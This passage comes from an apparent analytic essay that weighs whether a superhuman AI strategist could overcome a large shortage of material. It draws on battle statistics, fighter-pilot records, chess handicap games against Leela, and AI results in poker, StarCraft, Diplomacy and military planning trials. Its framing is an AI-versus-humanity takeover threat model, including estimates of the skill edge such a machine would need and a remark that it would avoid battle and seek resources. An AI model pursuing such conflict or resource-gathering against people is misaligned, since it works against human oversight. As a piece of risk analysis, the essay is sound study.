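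Abelson suggests that effects may build up in the same way in education, in advertising and in repeated decisions by policymakers who think alike. They may also build up in war. A side with a 60% chance of winning each battle will win a majority of 25 independent battles about 85% of the time. In a sample of commanders who win either 60% or 40% of their battles, skill explains 4% of the variance in one battle but 51% of the variance in the number of wins out of 25. This matches the earlier 51% because averaging over 25 battles shrinks the spread of luck to a fifth, which raises skill's share as much as making the spread of skill five times as wide.

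A small advantage can take many contests to add up, though. Lopez and his colleagues calculate that baseball's play-off rounds would need to be about 75 games long to favour the best teams as reliably as basketball's best-of-seven rounds do. *Randomness in Competitions* (2012) estimates that baseball's strongest team finishes a 162-game season with the best record only 31% of the time. This is a harder test than beating one opponent, because the team has to finish ahead of every other team in the league, some of them nearly as good. But few wars have anywhere near 162 battles over which an advantage could add up.

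The 85% figure also depends on the battles being independent, which they aren't in a real war, because the same winter, epidemic or fuel shortage can affect all of them. Suppose half the variance in luck comes from something all 25 battles share. The better side then wins a majority only about 64% of the time, hardly more often than it would win a single battle, because the shared luck doesn't average out.

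Battles also affect one another, because the loser of the first has fewer men for the second, and they may be less willing to fight. *Until the Bitter End?* (Lehmann and Zhukov, 2017) examines 597 battles from wars between states from 1939 to 2011 and finds that surrender spreads from one battle to the next. When the number of an army's soldiers who had recently surrendered was one standard deviation higher, the logarithm of the number surrendering in its next battle was 0.27 standard deviations higher. The paper's model predicts that, for the Soviet army in a typical summer battle of the Second World War, 300,000 recent prisoners would more than quadruple the number who surrendered. The Germans took about that many at Smolensk in 1941. Soldiers are also more likely to surrender if their senior officers have recently surrendered.

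Lehmann and Zhukov think soldiers learn from earlier surrenders that their comrades may not fight. An army that is losing badly might produce the same pattern, so they checked whether heavy casualties in earlier battles also predicted surrender, and found no clear sign that they did. This check can't rule out every other cause that neighbouring battles share, such as one encirclement that traps several armies. Either way, the first battles count for more than the later ones, which helps whoever wins them, even a worse strategist who gets lucky.

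The loser can also learn from defeat, or replace its losses, as Nolan's winners did. How much this matters depends on when the war ends. Suppose the side with the better general is small and collapses once it has lost two more battles than it has won, while its larger enemy collapses only once it is ten behind. With an even chance in each battle, the small side would win 17% of such wars, and with a 60% chance it would win 56%. If the enemy could fall twenty behind, the 17% would drop to 9%, but the 56% would barely change, because a side with a lasting edge either collapses early or pulls steadily ahead.

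Strategic depth is therefore a weak defence against an opponent who keeps winning more than half the battles, but a very good one if the extra time lets the defender learn. If that learning cut the small side's chance of winning each battle to 45%, it would win only about 5% of the wars in which its enemy could fall ten battles behind before losing. Nolan's brilliant losers seem to have started with better than even odds in each battle and ended with worse, as their enemies improved and brought more troops and weapons. A superhuman strategist might keep better than even odds for longer, but small differences in skill can't make up for a large and growing shortage of everything else.

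### Material strength has a narrow range too

The pessimists' argument about range restriction also applies to material. Hopelessly outnumbered armies usually avoid battle, and states that can't resist at all seldom start a war, so the lists contain few battles between very unequal forces.

The way researchers build their models can further narrow the range over which a factor varies. Lehmann and Zhukov report that national power explains almost none of the variation in surrender between battles. Their main models compare battles that the same country fought in the same war, and a country's population and steel production change too little between those battles to explain much, so the result doesn't show that material matters little.

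In the model battle, if skill alone varied five times as widely, its share of the variance would rise from 5% to 57%. If material also varied five times as widely, skill would explain 13%, material 80% and chance 7%. A pessimist who widens only the range of skill is describing something like a war between two comparable states, one of which has a superhuman strategist. That case is reasonable to consider, but most people who fear AI worry about a different one, in which a machine with almost no resources of its own comes into conflict with humanity.

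Such a machine might be far more than two standard deviations behind in material. If it were ten behind in material and ten ahead in skill, it would win about three battles in 100,000. It would need a skill advantage of more than 24 standard deviations to make the odds even. These figures extend the straight line even further than the ones that favour the pessimists, so they deserve at least as much suspicion. They also depend on the machine's material staying fixed, but a good strategist with almost no material would avoid battle and try to acquire more.

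## How widely human commanders differ in skill

The pessimists' argument assumes that human commanders differ little in skill. That could mean that generals are a select group, as similar to one another as major-league batters, or that the whole human range is narrow compared with what a machine could reach. Evidence about officers and pilots is relevant only to the first meaning. This evidence still matters, because if commanders differ enormously in skill but have little effect on results, a narrow range of skill can't explain why their effect is small.

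### Why the record might show little difference

Armies do much to make their commanders alike. Officers study the same campaigns and learn the same doctrine at staff college, and their superiors assess them for decades before they command an army. Good methods also spread between countries. By 1813 Napoleon's enemies had organised their armies into corps, as he had. German officers helped to reform the Ottoman army before the First World War, and one of them, Otto Liman von Sanders, commanded the army that defended Gallipoli, as Kılıç describes.

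Staffs probably even out the differences further. A review by the American research organisation RAND describes tests in which teams of three soldiers had to get a communications system working. Adding another soldier with a high aptitude score raised a team's chance of success by about 8%, so the ability of the whole team mattered. If the quality of a plan depended on the average ability of nine officers picked at random, headquarters would differ only a third as much as individuals do, because averaging over nine people divides the standard deviation by the square root of nine. But a commander has more influence than one officer in nine, because he can overrule his staff and often chose them himself.

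Even large differences between commanders won't affect results if good generals mostly fight other good generals. Two brilliant commanders who are equally brilliant leave the result to material and chance, just as two equally poor ones do. Governments have reason to send their best general against the enemy's best, and a long war tends to remove the worst on both sides. If the skill of individual commanders has variance s², and the skills of opposing commanders have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the gap between opponents is

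2s²(1 − ρ)

If commanders are paired at random, the correlation between opponents' skill (ρ) is 0 and the variance of the skill gap is 2s², where s² is the variance of skill among commanders. With a correlation of 0.8, the variance of the gap falls to 0.4s², a fifth as much. So if skill explained 5% of the variance in results among pairs matched that closely, it would explain about 21% if the same commanders were paired at random (skill's 5 units of variance would become 25, and the other 95 would stay the same). Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for generals, and 0.8 is probably too high. But the pessimists' case requires only that commanders who fight each other be similar in skill, even if commanders in general are not.

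### Five wins in a row

During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked its director, General Leslie Groves, how he would define a great general. Groves answered that anyone who had won five battles in a row could safely be called great, and that about three generals in a hundred met that standard. Fermi pointed out that if each battle is an even chance, about three generals in a hundred (½⁵, or one in 32) will win five in a row by luck.

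The story proves less than Fermi suggested. Suppose half of all generals win 60% of their battles and the other half win 40%. Then about 4.4% of them would win five in a row, and Groves's guess is too rough to distinguish that from 3.1%. But nearly nine in ten of the generals with five straight wins would come from the better half, so Groves's definition would be a fairly good test of skill. Fermi's calculation also assumes that every general fights five battles, and very few of those on Arsht's list can have fought that many.

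Fighter pilots make a better test, because there are thousands of them and some fought dozens of times. *Theory of aces*, by Simkin and Roychowdhury, retells Fermi's story to introduce a study of 2,894 German fighter pilots of the First World War. An ace is a pilot with at least five victories, and the most famous, Manfred von Richthofen, had 80. If every fight were an even chance, nobody would win 80 in a row. But German pilots won far more often than they lost, at least officially. Their air force credited them with 6,759 victories, while 810 of them were killed, died of wounds or were captured. The credited victories include some doubtful and shared ones, and many of the aircraft the Germans shot down were poorly armed.

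If we count only those victories and defeats, pilots lost 10.7% of their fights. At that rate, a pilot with average odds would win 80 fights in a row about once in 8,500 attempts, and the chance that at least one of 2,894 pilots would do so is about 29%. So Richthofen's score alone doesn't prove he was better than his comrades.

Simkin and Roychowdhury then calculated how the risk of defeat changed from fight to fight. About 25% of pilots lost their first recorded fight. Among those who had won four, only 7% lost the fifth, and after about ten fights the rate settled at around 3%. The weak pilots may have died early, or the survivors may have learned. Simkin and Roychowdhury assumed that each pilot had a fixed chance of losing, and looked for the mix of skill that best fitted the records. On that assumption, Richthofen's chance of losing a fight was most likely 2.5%, and about 27% of all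 the pilots were at least that good.

Luck explains the ranking of the top aces in this study, which people cite as evidence that success in war is luck. But the same figures imply very large differences between pilots lower down. A pilot who loses 2.5% of his fights has about a 60% chance of surviving 20 of them. One who loses 25%, the average for a first fight, has about a 0.3% chance. Some of the drop from 25% to 2.5% surely came from learning. To that extent the pilots differed less in talent, but a veteran was still far more dangerous than a beginner. Studies that RAND reviewed support the role of learning. In simulated air combat, the predicted chance of being shot down fell from 14% for pilots with 500 career flying hours to 3% for those with 4,000, although the best pilots may also stay in the service longest.

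The rate of about 3% after ten fights could mean that the surviving pilots were all about equally good, or that they were close to a skill ceiling, since even a perfect pilot can have an engine fail. Pessimists would prefer the first explanation and optimists the second, but the records fit both.

### Pilots who kept scoring

The German pilots of the Second World War differed more clearly in skill. *Killer Incentives* (Ager, Bursztyn and colleagues, 2021) collects monthly records for 5,081 of them, who together shot down about 55,000 aircraft. The top 1% accounted for 15% of the victories and the top 5% for 43%. If every pilot had the same odds in every fight and flew until he was shot down, luck alone would have given the top 1% about 6% of the victories and the top 5% about 20%. The actual shares were at least twice as large. Victories were probably even more concentrated among all fighter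 pilots, because the data leave out the majority, who never claimed one.

Skill was only part of the reason some pilots scored more than others. Pilots on the eastern front scored about three times as often per month as those in the west, and those who joined early had more time to score. Ager and colleagues think that luck played a large part, but that differences in skill are needed to explain the inequality.

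The main experiment by Ager and his colleagues is good evidence that some pilots were lastingly better than others. German radio and newspapers carried a daily military bulletin, which occasionally named a pilot for an outstanding score. In months when it did, pilots who had once flown in his squadron took more risks. Their victories rose from about 0.7 a month to 1.4, and their death rate from 2.7% to over 4.1%. The researchers had ranked the pilots by their earlier victories, so hindsight couldn't affect the ranking. The best pilots mostly responded by shooting down more aircraft, while average pilots mostly became more likely to die. The experiment also shows that a pilot's score depended partly on how much he wanted to raise it.

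Generals may well differ less in skill than pilots. By 1944 the Luftwaffe was sending half-trained young men into combat, whereas army commanders usually have long careers behind them. On the other hand, a pilot finds out within minutes whether he made the right decision, while a general has only a handful of major battles to learn from. His superiors have the same handful to judge him by, which makes it much harder to filter out poor commanders.

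### How bad generals survive

The filters let some very bad generals through. In 1805 the Austrian general Karl Mack advanced into Bavaria without waiting for his Russian allies, and Napoleon surrounded him at Ulm. About 25,000 of Mack's men surrendered there on 20 October. The French captured more than 60,000 Austrians in the whole campaign and suffered fewer than 2,000 casualties. Mack's government court-martialled and imprisoned him.

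The psychologist Norman Dixon tried to explain incompetent commanders in *On the Psychology of Military Incompetence* (1976). He thought serious failures often came from a commander's personality rather than a lack of intelligence. He blamed authoritarian traits: little curiosity, a dislike of new ideas, and too much self-assurance to see trouble coming. In *Overconfidence and War* (2004), Dominic Johnson similarly stresses how often leaders overrate their own side and underrate the enemy.

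In *Military Misfortunes* (1990), Eliot Cohen and John Gooch blame military disasters on organisations rather than individual commanders. They point out that the same army may win in one situation and fail badly in the next. They describe three basic failures: failing to learn from past experience, to anticipate what is coming, and to adapt once it has come. An army that fails in all three ways at once suffers a catastrophe. If they are right, commanders differ less in skill than famous disasters suggest, because a better general in the same organisation might have lost too.

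Historians can easily confuse a commander's failures with failures that had other causes. Braxton Bragg, a Confederate general in the American Civil War, relied on frontal assaults, quarrelled with his subordinates and repeatedly failed to follow up his successes. Many historians rank him among the worst commanders of the war, but his biographer Earl Hess thinks he also became a scapegoat for defeats that weren't all his fault. It is just as hard to tell how much new commanders contributed to the Ottoman army's recovery between 1912 and 1915. The army retired many of its commanders in those years, but Kılıç notes that it also abolished the reserve units that had failed in the Balkans and made it easier to move regiments between divisions.

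I would not be surprised if both accounts were right about different disasters. Either way, terrible generals can exist without having much effect on the statistics. Suppose one commander in 50 wins 10% of his battles instead of 50%. That would make an enormous difference to his army, but it would account for only a little over 1% of the variance in results. So Mack doesn't refute the optimists' first premise. He does make it hard to say that all commanders are about equally skilled, though the extra variation he adds is all among the worst commanders.

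### Whether intelligence is what varies

If Dixon is right, commanders may differ widely in temperament and much less in intelligence. It would help to know how much intelligence improves military performance, and the best evidence comes from enlisted soldiers. The American armed forces give recruits an aptitude test and sort them into categories by their scores. Orvis, Childress and Polich (1992), in *Effect of Personnel Quality on the Performance of Patriot Air Defense System*, compared these scores with how well soldiers operated Patriot anti-aircraft missiles in simulated air battles. RAND's later review gives the main results for the highest and lowest categories tested:

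| Result in the simulation | Highest category | Lowest category |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile aircraft destroyed, out of 78 | 53 | 42 |
| Hits on the places defended, out of 28 | 10 | 14 |
| Missiles used for ten tactically correct kills | 20 | 24 |

Moving up one score category helped at least as much as another year of experience. The differences between the signal teams were larger. In serving units, a team whose average score fell in the highest category had an 89% chance of getting its system working in time, compared with 29% for a team in the lowest. Tank gunners with higher scores also did better in a firing exercise.

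So intelligence, or whatever the test measures, helps people fight. But most of this research dates from the 1980s and concerns tasks with a fairly clear right answer, such as choosing which aircraft to shoot at with a Patriot missile, rather than strategic questions such as whether a war is worth fighting. People in the lowest category would also rarely become officers, so the figures cover a range that armies have mostly filtered out by the time they choose generals. There is little evidence about jobs above this technical level. Horowitz, Roberts and Pechacek write in *Understanding and Managing Military Personnel Quality* that fifty years of research have taught little about which personal attributes lead to superior military performance.

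Armies also don't seem to promote mainly for intelligence. *Intellectual Capital* (Spain, Mohundro and Banks, 2015) covers 13 years of graduates from West Point, the US Army's academy. Officers whose cognitive ability was one standard deviation higher had 29% lower odds of early promotion to major, 18% lower odds of early promotion to lieutenant colonel and 32% lower odds of selection to command a battalion. The selection boards did not see test scores.

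This comparison has a problem because it holds the cadets' academic grades constant. Of two cadets with equal grades, the one with the higher test score has probably worked less hard, so the army may have good reason to prefer the other. Spain and colleagues partly address this by sorting the officers by their cadet ratings for military duties, which they treat as a sign of motivation. They found the same pattern at every rating level.

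Spain and colleagues offer several possible explanations. Clever officers may spend more time at graduate school and so collect fewer reports from the field. Their superiors may mistake their questions for disloyalty, or the officers may lose heart in a culture that prizes action over thought. Very clever people may also make worse junior officers if their soldiers can't identify with them. The commander of a special operations selection team said the team avoided candidates with high intelligence scores because they took too long to decide. Spain and colleagues find it almost inconceivable that intelligence wouldn't help a general with strategy. That seems reasonable to me, but they have no data on generals.

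The Ottoman records do cover the highest ranks. In Kılıç's figures, good marks at the military academy helped officers reach the middle ranks and somewhat beyond, but made no difference to who reached the top. Membership of the Committee of Union and Progress, the party that came to dominate the government, helped a great deal at every stage.

This gives some support to both sides. If armies choose generals for diligence, toughness and political connections, those generals may vary widely in strategic ability, which counts against the pessimists' view that generals are a tightly selected group. But then the best strategist in a country may never have commanded anything larger than a company, or may have left to run a business. The great captains would be the best of those who got the job, and perhaps somewhat short of the best that people can do, which would leave more room to outperform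 them than their fame suggests.

### Nerve

Much of what armies look for in a commander has little to do with working out the best plan. At Gallipoli in 1915 Mustafa Kemal, later the first president of Turkey, commanded a division in reserve. When Australian and New Zealand troops landed, he moved to hold the heights above them without waiting for permission. He told one regiment, "I do not expect you to attack. I am ordering you to die." The order was meant to gain time for other troops to arrive, and it did. Kemal needed judgement to see which hill mattered, but he also needed the nerve to act without orders and soldiers who would obey him.

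A battle record can't separate a commander's planning from his ability to inspire soldiers, and the study of Union captains didn't measure planning. Wellington attributed part of Napoleon's value to how soldiers fought in his presence, an effect that a cleverer man who couldn't inspire them would not have matched.

If generalship is mostly nerve and the power to inspire, its measured effect is weak evidence about the value of intelligence. A small effect would not show that a far more intelligent strategist would gain little, because intelligence may hardly have varied in the sample. Napoleon's record would also be poor evidence of what a brilliant mind can do, since his men may have won his battles by fighting harder. Suppose that generalship explains 5% of the variance in results and that intelligence accounts for a tenth of that. Intelligence would then explain 0.5% of the variance, a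 correlation of about 0.07. In a sample of 600 battles, luck alone typically produces correlations of about 0.04, so a historian could easily miss the effect even with every general's intelligence test scores.

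## How machine strategists have done in games and military trials

Chess programs can now start without a knight and still easily beat some of the world's best players in fast games. When a grandmaster has an hour to think, the same handicap leads to a close match. Military history has no equivalent, because nobody can make a much better strategist fight with a measured shortage of troops. Games can therefore help answer the questions, left open by the generals' records, of how far play can rise above the best humans and how much material the extra skill is worth.

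### An amateur with an extra queen

Chess players measure skill by Elo ratings, which predict results from the gap between two players. If the stronger player is D points ahead, his expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 200 points means an expected score of about 76%, and a lead of 400 means about 91%.

In the 2023 blog post *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal tried to find out how much extra material an ordinary player needs to beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. Stockfish had an estimated rating of 3549, and Magnus Carlsen, the best human player, had 2853. That gap of almost 700 points is about as large as the one between Carlsen and a strong club player, and Carlsen should score only about 2% against the program. titotal was rated around 1100, which by the Elo formula gives one chance in 1.3 million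 of winning a game with equal material.

When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. When it started without its two bishops, titotal won two out of four. When it started without a rook, titotal lost about 20 games in a row before drawing one, and played another 30 or so before winning one. The winning method was to avoid blunders and swap pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count, a queen is worth nine points and a pawn one, so a player with an extra queen starts with 39 points against 30. Once all the bishops and knights are gone, the score is 27 to 18. The advantage has then grown from 30% to 50%, and the program has few pieces left for setting traps.

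titotal concluded that some shortages of resources are too large for any intelligence to overcome. That must be right, but the experiment made the program look weaker than it needed to be. Stockfish looks for the moves that would work best against perfect replies. When it is a queen down, perfect replies beat everything, so its way of choosing moves gives it little help in finding the ones most likely to confuse an amateur. titotal suspected as much, and thought a human grandmaster might do better at these odds by picking traps that a weak player would fall into.

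### Programs that expect mistakes

The volunteers behind Leela Chess Zero, a free chess program, have since built versions that do this. They trained them for games in which the stronger side starts with pieces missing, using opponents that imitate human play. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of titotal's essay, *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, beat Stockfish on the first try when Stockfish started without a rook, but lost badly to a version of Leela that started without its queen.

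Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) describes two matches in 2024 that show how much the special training helped. In March an ordinary version of Leela, playing without a knight, lost to the grandmaster David Navara. In December a version trained for handicap games beat Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost the same as Navara's. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports a similar success against a third grandmaster, Aleksandr Lenderman, in somewhat slower games.

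Joel Benjamin, a former American champion, then narrowly beat Leela in the first knight-odds match with long thinking times. The day after it ended, Fabiano Caruana, the world number two, played Leela in fast games with the same handicap and scored half a point out of nine, according to the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025). Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) gives results from a larger test at rook odds, with long games in a prize event and fast games against grandmasters in the world's top 50. The results for the heaviest handicap in the table below come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Times in the table are for the whole game, plus a few seconds for each move.

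| Leela starts without | Human opponent | Human's time | Points, Leela–human |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight (ordinary version) | Navara | Mostly 3 min + 2 sec | 3–7 |
| A knight | Liang | Mostly 3 min + 2 sec | 9½–4½ |
| A knight | Caruana | 3 min + 2 sec | 8½–½ |
| A knight | Lenderman | 15 min + 10 sec | 15–3 |
| A knight | Benjamin | 60 min + 30 sec | 3½–4½ |
| A rook | Top-50 grandmasters | Mostly 3 min + 2 sec | 44½–14½ |
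| A rook | Jerusalem players, average rating 2166 | 90 min + 30 sec | 22–9 |
| A queen, while the human lacks a knight | Jeffery Xiong | 3 min + 1 sec | 14–20 |

Leela normally took only a second or two per move, however much time its human opponent had. In Jerusalem it ran on home computers and played up to a dozen games at once.

Xiong's win shows that a handicap can still be too large for the engine to overcome, but that few people can exploit one. The organisers offered $300 to the first strong titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive games. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the time limit shown, and only Xiong, one of the world's best fast-chess players, succeeded. He had a losing score on his first day, and said that practice against the queen-odds version had helped. Blass, in *What is the biggest odds that engines will be able to beat*, expects top players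 to learn in this way and to do better in a rematch after drawing a handicap match.

Casual games make Leela look a little stronger than it is. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people tend to move on to a harder handicap once they start winning, but keep trying the same one while they are losing. Leela's speed also tempts people to play too fast. These problems matter less in the prize events, where the players had a reason to be careful.

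In Jerusalem, nobody beat Leela at rook odds with an accuracy score below 97%, as judged by Stockfish, and some players lost with scores above 90%. Leela kept the position complicated until the human overlooked something. It could win only through such mistakes, because a player with an extra rook who made none would win every game, however clever the opponent. An amateur who copied Stockfish's moves would surely manage this. titotal similarly suggests that people working with a less intelligent AI that they can control might defeat a much more intelligent one. The handicap results measure the value of skill against people without a machine's help.

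### What a piece is worth

Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) equates each point of material with about 70 rating points, counting a knight as 3, a rook as 4.6 and a queen as 9. So if Leela gives up a queen instead of a knight, an evenly matched human should be rated about 420 points lower. The Jerusalem event suggests a higher figure. Afterwards the developers estimated that in long games an evenly matched opponent would be rated about 2600 at knight odds and 2400 at rook odds, a difference of 200 rating points for 1.6 points of material, or 125 per point.

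Giving up the first piece lowers Leela's rating far more than giving up later ones. If Leela at full strength is about as good as Stockfish, giving up a knight lowers its rating from around 3550 to 2600, more than 300 points for each point of material. This is probably because losing a knight turns an even position into a theoretically lost one. After that, the program depends on human mistakes, and giving up more material just means it needs more of them.

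The value of an extra piece also depends on the strength of the player who has it. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster quoted by titotal who helps run the Leela matches, thinks a knight is worth about 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is an international master, and about 600 when he plays his own students, who are rated around 1800. Among eight-year-olds it may be worth only 50, because they lose pieces by accident all the time.

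In *Allowing Differently Strong Chess Players to Play at An Equal Level*, Hintze had Stockfish play itself at 20 levels of strength and with 20 combinations of missing pieces. Unlike Kaufman, Hintze found that weaker settings lost more rating than stronger ones when they gave up material. Hintze thinks this is partly because strong programs draw so many games, and warns that no program plays like a human. Kaufman's experience is probably the better guide to contests with people. If he is right, extra resources help only those who know how to use them, and humanity's resources would protect it less if people are closer to the eight-year-olds at strategy than to the masters.

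Extra time also helps the human a great deal. At rook odds, Leela performs like a player rated 2909 in fast games and 2321 in long ones, a difference of almost 600 points. At the two exchange rates above, giving a human an hour and a half instead of three minutes is worth between five and nine points of material, roughly a rook or a queen. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that Hikaru Nakamura, another of the world's best players, lost 14–2 at knight odds in fast games and 9½–4½ at rook odds. Yet Kaufman guessed in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* that ten minutes plus five seconds a move would make the knight-odds match about even.

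If war is similar, a machine's skill should make up for a larger disadvantage in material in an air battle, where people have minutes or seconds to decide, than in planning a campaign, where a staff may have months.

These handicaps are not equivalent to shortages of troops. A knight is about 8% of a chess army, but between two equally strong masters, playing without one is a handicap of 800 to 1,000 rating points, enough to lose about 99 games in 100. Armies outnumbered three to one have done much better than that, though partly because they could avoid hopeless fights. An AI with no army would be far worse off than Leela without a knight.

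### Secrecy and chance

Unlike chess players, generals can't see everything the enemy has. Machines took longer to master games with hidden information, but they have now mastered several. In Stratego, a board game about war, each player hides the ranks of his pieces until they meet an enemy piece. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced DeepNash, a program that played at the level of human experts and reached third place among the players on an online site, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) introduced a program that surpassed the best humans. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) did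 the same for a form of chess in which players can't see all of the enemy's pieces.

The size of the machine's lead is clearest in Generals.io, a real-time strategy game in which Straka and colleagues trained a superhuman agent. Each player sees only his own squares and those next to them, and has to find and capture the enemy's base. Both players move at the same time, every half second. The agent won 74% of its games against the player the community regards as the best ever, which corresponds to a lead of about 180 rating points, compared with almost 700 in chess. It won 88% of its games against humans in the lowest group, so even fairly ordinary players sometimes beat it.

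People probably won some of these games by doing things that other programs never tried, rather than because the agent was unlucky or guessed wrong about where the enemy was. The agent won all 13 games against one program and 22 of 23 against another, which had reached the top 25 of the public rankings, and it lost the remaining game because of a connection failure. If luck gave every opponent the same chance of winning as the weaker humans had, a run like that would happen only about once in 75 times. A better agent might learn to deal with what people did.

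The agent also seems able to work out much of what its opponent is hiding. Straka and colleagues found a part of its network that appears to track the enemy's base. The network divides the map into 64 blocks. After the armies had met but before the base was visible, this part concentrated on the correct block 32% of the time and on that block or an adjacent one 79% of the time, compared with 1.6% and 12% for random guesses. Straka and colleagues did not establish that the agent uses this information to choose its moves, but the result suggests that an army's visible movements can give away a position that its commander chose at random and never revealed.

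Poker adds chance through the cards. In 2017 Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, played 120,000 hands of two-player poker against four leading professionals and won about 15 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per 100 hands. If luck typically moves the result of one hand by 15 big blinds, it typically moves the total over 400 hands by 15 × √400, or 300 big blinds. The program's edge over those 400 hands is 60 big blinds, so a professional would still finish ahead about 42% of the time. Over all 120,000 hands, the edge is 18,000 big blinds and the typical effect of luck is about 5,200.

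A superhuman poker player can therefore look barely better than a good human for a whole evening. If chance matters as much in war, a superhuman general would also look barely better than a good human one in a single battle, although the stakes in war are not spread evenly over thousands of contests, as they are in poker. *AI's Inhuman Advantage* (Scharre, 2023) describes how the professionals also found situations that Libratus handled badly. Libratus's developers fixed these overnight.

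### Speed and coordination

In computer war games such as StarCraft II, players direct many units at once while gathering resources and scouting. Scharre says programs with no limit on their speed are practically invincible in small fights, because they can move each unit out of the way of enemy fire. That speed is a real military advantage, but winning this way is little evidence of skill at strategy.

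DeepMind therefore limited how often its StarCraft program, AlphaStar, could act and how much of the map it could see at once. In 2019 this version reached the game's highest league and ranked above 99.8% of the human players on the official ladder, but it was still far from beating the best professionals as reliably as chess programs do. The limits seem to have removed much of the program's lead.

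An AI keeps some of its advantage even when it reacts no faster than a human. OpenAI Five, which plays Dota 2, had a 200-millisecond delay to match human reactions, yet it won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against members of the public. Its five separate players timed their attacks precisely and without waste, which human teams find very difficult. Scharre argues that armies would gain a great deal from command and control of this quality.

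He also reports that the StarCraft and Dota programs relied heavily on small-unit tactics and may have neglected long-term planning as a result. Programs tend to stick with the first way of winning they find, and quick reflexes are easier to discover than a good long-term plan. In simulated dogfights run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, an AI beat an experienced pilot 15–0, partly by firing head-on at an approaching aircraft. Training rules forbid pilots to take that shot because it risks a collision. The AI had found a better tactic, but one that only a very precise pilot could use.

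### Bargaining

Diplomacy is closer to the political side of war. Seven players, each controlling a European power before the First World War, negotiate in private and then move at the same time. No rule makes them keep their promises. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played 40 games in an online league, negotiating with its human opponents in writing. It scored more than twice their average and finished in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. That was a strong performance, but well short of the lead machines have in chess.

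In the game Diplomacy, six opponents can unite against whoever is winning, which probably holds back a better player more than secrecy does. The game also rewards understanding people, because even a brilliant move is useless if it depends on an ally who can't see its point. As Scharre points out, programs that have played only against themselves develop habits that humans don't share, so developers have to train them on human games as well.

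Newer work uses general-purpose language models. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that lets such models play the full game, including the negotiations, without special training. The larger models did best, though results varied widely between matches. *DipLLM* (2025) tested a language model on the version without negotiation. The model played one power, and copies of Cicero or another program played the other six.

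These experiments rank programs against one another, so they can't show how far any of them is above or below good human players. They do suggest that bargaining improves with general ability. But in *Not Yet*, language models lost to humans at Colonel Blotto, a simple game about dividing troops, so a model can be very capable in general and still play such a game poorly.

### A program in place of a staff

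Tests on military problems go back at least to 2005, when DARPA tried out a program called RAID. It predicted what an enemy would do over the next 30 minutes of a city battle and recommended how to respond. *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) describes two experiments in which a commander fought simulated battles against five experienced wargamers. The commander had 18 four-man teams and five armoured vehicles, and the wargamers controlled 20 three-man teams of guerrillas.

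Each battle took place twice, several days apart, with the same commander, mission and starting positions. The commander relied on RAID in one version and on a staff of four human experts in the other. The enemy players did not know which he was using, and could not tell afterwards. The score combined progress with the mission, enemy losses, and the avoidance of friendly and civilian casualties. The design is unusually good because it changes the planner and keeps almost everything else the same.

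RAID was much better than the staff at predicting the enemy. Its average error in predicting the positions of enemy teams was half as large, and it recognised demoralised teams 10 to 15 minutes sooner. But this made little difference to the results of the battles. The commander did better with RAID in 11 of the 18 pairs, and if RAID made no difference, a result at least that good would still happen by chance about 24% of the time. In the nine pairs of the second experiment, his average score was 75.5 with RAID and 72.3 with the staff, a gain of about a third of the standard deviation of 10 points. Ownby and Kott put the statistical significance at 81%, below the 95% that researchers usually require.

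Optimists can take some comfort from this, because halving the error in predicting the enemy was worth only about three points. However, both sides could see all of each other's forces, so there was less to work out than in a real battle. The battles were also small and lasted only about two hours. RAID was a specialised program from 2005, and just matching four experts was a success for it. The commander had to follow its general recommendations, so the result also leaves out the difficulty of persuading officers to trust a plan.

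### The Air Force's planning sprints

The US Air Force began a series of experiments called DASH in 2025. In the first, programmers spent two weeks building AI tools for staff officers, who then used them in a wargame. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports that the tools made the staff's decisions seven times as fast, a result that concerns only speed.

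In the second experiment, the software made recommendations in less than ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as the human teams, according to Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy*. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, but the tools were only about as accurate as the humans. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that some of the output contained things the AI had made up. Thousands of options can be a burden if an officer has to find the bad ones.

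In the third experiment, held in Las Vegas in September 2025, the best machines were ahead on quality too. Breaking Defense describes how the Air Force gave tools from half a dozen companies and personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain the same problems. Some were routine, such as planning an airstrike or redirecting aircraft after an attack on their base. Others were stranger, such as protecting a disabled navy ship that was drifting. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *Human machine teaming in battle management* gives the results:

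| | Time to produce courses of action | Share judged viable |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI tools | Under a minute | 97% |
| Human personnel | About 19 minutes | 48% |

This large difference suggests that AI can already do an important part of a staff's work better than the staff. But the table compares the best of several tools with ordinary human performance. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) notes that the Air Force chose a complicated scenario of a kind that its training doesn't usually cover. The humans were therefore probably at their worst.

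More importantly, the test measured only whether plans were viable, meaning that they could work with the available fuel, aircraft and time. Two viable plans can differ enormously in how well they would do against an enemy who fights back, and a viable plan can still serve a foolish purpose. The result is more like showing that a machine seldom makes illegal moves in a game than showing that it would win. RAID's results were less impressive, but its trials measured what happened in the battle.

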